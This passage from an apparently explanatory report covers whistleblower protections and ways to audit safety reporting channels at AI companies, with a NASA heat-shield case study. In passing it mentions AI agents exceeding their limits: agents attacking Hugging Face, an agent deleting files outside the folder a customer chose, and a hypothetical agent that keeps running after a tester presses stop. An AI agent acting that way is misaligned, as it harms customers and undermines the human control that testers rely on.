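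Coxon was one of several causes. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules that week. When Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company, they asked about its agents' behaviour, on which they could ask detailed questions. Coxon's claim about the next decade drew attention to AI but gave them no particular test or decision to investigate.

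The attention did not lead to a law that autumn. President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that legislation could not be rushed. With the House about to break until after the elections, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the break and hold a vote on AI safeguards, Saxena reports. In November, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, although many may have been thinking of electricity bills.

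Anthropic, the company he left, did not announce that it would withdraw or delay a model. A spokesperson said the company would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases.

Publicity suited Coxon's purpose better than it would suit Hanna's. He wanted to change an industry, had already given up his job, and could state his opinion without describing a confidential test. Hanna wants her company to fix one fault, and she wants to keep her job. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably help her more than him, even if he had written to Congress, because she names a product, a date and a way people could be hurt. A court might find the danger he described too general to count as "specific", although the harm would be far worse.

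### Employees of listed companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud if their company is listed on a stock market. It also covers subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed company's accounts. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are listed in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, started as private companies. Their employees' rights change when their company starts selling shares to the public, so an employee of any of the three should check the SEC's public database for a current registration of the company's shares before relying on the act.

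Employees of private companies can also report securities fraud to the SEC. If they suffer retaliation for it, they can sue directly in federal court for double back pay. They may also receive 10% to 30% of the money the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. The Legal 500 points out that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no such reward.

Hanna's warning about the ventilation is not a report of fraud, so Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect it on its own. The Legal 500 gives "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI, as an example of fraud in the industry. The SEC has settled AI washing charges against two investment advisers. A false claim about safety could also mislead investors if it concerned a product important enough to affect the share price.

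Listed companies make many more public statements than private ones that an engineer can compare with her own results. If the company tells investors in its annual report that the agent cannot change files outside the folder a customer has chosen, the three deletions in Hanna's tests contradict it. She could send the SEC that sentence and the dates of the three test runs, without having to prove that the agent would ever hurt anyone.

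## Judging whether a reporting channel works

To judge whether a reporting channel works, a board member, auditor or regulator needs to know what happened to earlier reports, because a company can publish a generous reporting policy and still ignore most of what its employees report. AI companies publish no figures on this, but a director can demand them and an auditor can refuse to sign off without them.

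### Six figures to request

| Figure | How it can mislead | What else to request |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees each year | A low number may mean safe products or frightened staff | Figures for each team, plus objections made by email or in meetings |
| Share of reports with a name attached | A high share may mean trust, or that frightened people don't report at all | The change over several years |
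| Time to answer | The company may count an automatic acknowledgment as an answer | Share answered before the release went ahead |
| Share that changed a decision | Trivial changes count, and staff may report only what they are sure to win | The decision before and after each report |
| Later careers of people who reported | Some leave by choice, and nobody can trace anonymous reporters | The same figures for colleagues in similar jobs |
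| Releases delayed | Most delays have other causes | The original date and the reason recorded at the time |

The number of reports is the easiest figure to misread. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that many executive teams had a stated goal of zero reports. In a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, they point out that a company can easily reach this goal by not telling employees about the channel. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

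Suppose two AI companies each have 2,000 employees, and last year one received 6 safety reports from employees and the other received 60. To find out whether the first company has fewer faults or its employees just report fewer of them, an auditor needs a measure that doesn't depend on employees reporting, such as the number of serious faults that customers found after release. If customers found as many at both companies, employees at the first were probably missing faults or keeping quiet about them.

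A company's average response time can hide slow answers to the most serious reports. If a company answers 19 complaints about expenses and office conduct in 3 days each, and one objection to a launch in 40 days, its average is under 5 days. The launch may have gone ahead a month before the objection was answered. If the average counts only hotline reports, it also leaves out any concern that an employee emailed directly to the launch manager.

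To judge whether reporting a concern harms people's careers, an auditor needs a comparison group. Suppose 20 people put their names to reports in 2024 and 5 of them had left by the end of 2026, while only 10% of colleagues in similar jobs left. At that rate, the auditor would have expected 2 departures. Chance alone would produce 5 or more about 4% of the time, so the auditor has good reason to read those 5 personnel files, but the result does not prove retaliation. The auditor should compare ratings, pay and promotions in the same way, since a manager can punish someone without dismissing them. Counting legal claims is a poor substitute because so few employees file one.

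### More reports, fewer lawsuits

The largest study of internal reporting suggests that directors should worry more if a channel receives few reports than if it receives many. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. Companies that received more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts.

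The two researchers reported the size of the effect in an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies and is summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the difference between an average company and one that used it more than five out of six companies did. Over the next three years, the company that used the system more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The researchers found no evidence that its employees went to regulators more often.

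If the number of reports mainly reflected the number of problems, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers deal with problems early. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the researchers found that companies with weaker governance used their reporting systems less. A director therefore can't expect to cut settlements by a fifth just by advertising the hotline.

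The reports concerned matters such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety. An investigator can often establish whether money is missing, but an engineer who objects to a launch is making a forecast, which is harder to check and of little use to check after the launch. Accidents are also much rarer than lawsuits, so a company could improve its handling of safety objections for years without its accident record visibly changing. The finding still gives directors a reason to ask why, for example, a team of 300 engineers has not objected to anything in two years.

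### What employees say they would do

An auditor might ask employees whether they would report a danger. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) tested how well people predict whether they would. At a university in Amsterdam, an experimenter told students about a sensory deprivation study in which earlier participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recruiting fellow students for a repeat of the study, without mentioning the harm. He then left the student alone for seven minutes in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee.

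| Response | Predicted by 138 students who read a description | Actual behaviour of 149 students |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused but did not report | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The share of students who said they would report when asked to imagine the situation was about seven times the share who reported when they faced it. Personality tests did not distinguish those who reported from those who complied, so a company can't solve the problem by hiring braver people. Of the 14 who reported, 9 had also written the message the experimenter wanted. If he had looked only at what they handed him, he would have counted them as willing helpers. A launch manager can make the same mistake about a tester who signs off on a release and then calls the hotline.

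The 9.4% does not estimate how many engineers would report a dangerous product. The students had a few minutes to decide, no professional duty and no colleagues to consult, which probably discouraged reporting. But they also had no job to lose, and the ethical problem was much plainer than three odd results in 200 test runs. The experiment is better evidence that an auditor's survey should ask employees what they did the last time they had a doubt about a release, because their predictions about a future one are likely to be too flattering.

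Surveys of people who reported wrongdoing give a rough idea of how often they face reprisals. In 2010 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears US federal employees' appeals, surveyed more than 40,000 of them. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed others had identified them as the source said they had experienced or been threatened with reprisals. These are employees' own judgments, and some may have blamed a report for a bad review they would have received anyway. Federal staff are also harder to dismiss than engineers at a private company. If an AI company claims that none of its employees has suffered for reporting, its auditor should ask how the company would find out about reprisals.

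### Counting the launches that went well

An auditor who starts with an accident and looks backwards for warnings, as investigators usually do, will misjudge the reporting channel. Suppose a company approved 200 launches over several years. Employees formally objected to 40 of them, and 4 of the 200 led to incidents.

| | Incident | No incident | Total | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
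| Formal objection | 3 | 37 | 40 | 7.5% |
| No objection | 1 | 159 | 160 | 0.625% |
| All launches | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2% |

The auditor should compare the two rates in the last column, which show that an incident was 12 times as likely after an objection (7.5%) as without one (0.625%). A journalist who investigates the 4 incidents will find that employees had warned about 3 of them (75%), and may conclude that managers ignore people who are usually right. A manager who remembers the 40 objections will reply that 37 of them (92.5%) came before launches that went well. Both figures are correct, but neither compares launches that drew objections with launches that didn't.

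An objection can therefore be worth acting on even though most objections are not followed by an incident. Suppose a delay costs $2 million and always removes the danger. After an objection, the delay pays for itself if an incident would do more than about $27 million of damage ($2 million ÷ 0.075). Without an objection, the damage would have to exceed $320 million.

The ratio of 12 is uncertain because it is based on only 4 incidents. If one of the 3 incidents that followed disputed launches had instead followed an undisputed launch, the ratio would fall to 4. If objections were unrelated to danger, at least 3 of the 4 incidents would still fall among the 40 disputed launches by chance about 2.6% of the time.

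The table also counts an objection as mistaken whenever the launch went well. Suppose managers fixed the fault in 15 of the 40 cases and launched the other 25 products unchanged, and all 3 incidents came from those 25. The 15 objections that led to fixes may have been the most valuable, but they appear among the 37 that preceded no incident, so a company that is better at acting on warnings will seem to have more false alarms. The incident rate after an ignored objection would be 12%, compared with 7.5% across all 40 objections.

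Hindsight distorts the count in the other direction. After an incident, people search old messages and find a remark that something felt slightly off, but nobody searches for such remarks after a launch that went well. The auditor should decide what counts as an objection before looking at the outcomes, and ideally have someone who doesn't know the outcomes classify the messages.

### The Artemis II heat shield

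In April 2026, NASA's Artemis II mission took four astronauts around the Moon and back despite a public objection to its heat shield. In the table above, it would be one of the 37 disputed launches that went well.

The Orion capsule's heat shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away as it absorbs heat. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, chunks broke off. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material because it was not permeable enough. By then the Artemis II capsule already had its shield, which was even less permeable. NASA kept the shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere, according to Wattles (2026), in *NASA is about to send people to the moon in a spacecraft*. Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate* reports that a new shield would have significantly delayed a mission already running years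 late.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who left NASA in 2019, compared this plan to "playing Russian roulette", according to Fortune (2026). In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026), he objected that NASA's main computer tool estimated when cracks would start but not how they would grow. He added that engineers had calibrated it on samples 4 to 6 inches wide, while the shield is 16.5 feet across. He also wrote that 40% to 45% of the medium and large pieces lost on Artemis I had come off during the first burst of heating, so a new path "would do little to prevent" further losses.

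NASA answered that flight data, ground tests and engineering models supported its decision. On January 8, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a three-hour meeting that he said was meant to gauge dissenting opinions. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had helped review the Artemis I damage, arrived with serious doubts and left persuaded. He told Wattles that the tool had matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that cracked the first shield, though he accepted that it could not predict how cracks grow. Camarda, however, says that Isaacman began by declaring the decision final and that NASA did not let Camarda present his case. If so, NASA was explaining a decision that dissenters could no longer change, although Olivas's change of mind suggests that the explanation was a serious one.

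NASA reported that the capsule splashed down safely on April 10. It later counted 9 spots where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I. This is strong evidence against Camarda's claim about the new path, because about 41 to 46 spots might have remained if the path had prevented only the losses after the first burst of heating. The count is consistent with the prediction of Orion's programme manager. Before the landing, National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reported that he expected some loss of charred material, but less than on Artemis I. However, NASA was assessing its own decision and was still testing samples of the shield in the autumn.

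The safe return is much weaker evidence than the count of damaged spots, because the critics expected it too. Camarda thought the crew would probably get home and feared that NASA would then conclude its decision-making was sound. Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who also criticised the plan, put the risk of the shield failing at between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. Suppose a director had thought before the flight that the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 5 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of a safe return was 80% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so after the landing she should lower her confidence in the 1-in-5 figure only from 50% to 44%.

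A long run of good results can be misleading, as the space shuttle's record shows. In the early 1980s, NASA estimated the chance of a deadly failure at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The shuttle eventually failed on 2 of its 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5, Wattles reports. Even at that higher rate, there was about a 70% chance that the first 24 flights would all return safely, as they did before Challenger.

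An auditor would learn more about NASA's reporting channel from its files than from the splashdown. Camarda alleges that engineers filed a dissenting opinion when NASA abandoned the shield's earlier honeycomb design after a test flight in 2014, and that the programme's leaders dismissed it. If NASA has that dissent on file, an auditor could see whether the engineers predicted that the replacement would crack and why the leaders went ahead anyway. The leaders may have had good reasons, since NASA says the honeycomb shield had cracked during manufacture.

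### A short audit

An auditor with access to a company's records and staff could carry out the following checks in a few weeks.

1. Get a list of every launch decision in the past two years from the release records. The reporting office's own list will leave out launches that nobody used the channel to question.
2. Search emails, test reports and meeting notes for objections to those launches, using a definition written beforehand. Add the formal reports and fill in the four cells of the table above, noting separately which objections led to a change.
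3. Read the full file for every incident, 10 randomly chosen launches that went well after an objection, and 10 that had none. For each objection, record who answered it, whether that person could delay the launch, and whether the answer came before the launch and dealt with the request.
4. Interview 20 employees chosen by the auditor, without their managers present or aware of who is on the list. Ask about the last doubt each of them had and what they did with it.
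5. Compare the pay, ratings and departures of people who objected with those of similar colleagues. The auditor should do this personally, so that managers do not receive a list of people who used the hotline.
6. Submit a test report and follow it until somebody makes a decision.

For the last check, the auditor needs a non-executive director's approval. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when, as with fire drills. Suppose that ten working days before a release, a volunteer on the testing team uses the anonymous form to report an invented fault, in which an agent kept running after the tester pressed stop in 2 of 60 runs. The volunteer asks the company to postpone the release until it finds the cause. The auditor has put matching results in the test database so that a routine check won't reveal that the fault is invented. The director ends the exercise as soon as someone decides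 whether to postpone, before the company changes a real release or accuses anyone of hiding a fault.

The hotline staff open the report on Tuesday and send it to the legal department on Thursday. A lawyer forwards it to the launch manager the following Wednesday. He marks it "known issue" that afternoon without asking the safety team to review the results, and the volunteer gets a reply on Thursday. The company has answered in nine working days, well within a 30-day target, so its statistics will show a prompt response. But the only person who judged the report was responsible for meeting the release date. Pilots' confidential reports go to NASA instead of the FAA to avoid a similar conflict.

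The auditor should also check whether anyone tried to find out who wrote the report. If the launch manager asked his team who had run 60 tests of the stop button, the anonymous form did not protect the volunteer from the person most likely to resent the report. A test cannot show how the company would treat a real objector over the next two years, because the director will protect the volunteer. The auditor has to judge that from the interviews and the career records.

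The company can easily fix the channel in this example by sending any report that questions a release to the safety team and a named director on the day it arrives. The auditor should repeat the test a few months later with a different volunteer and a different fault. If the second report also reaches only the launch manager before the release date, the board should tell employees to bring urgent objections directly to the named director until the channel works.
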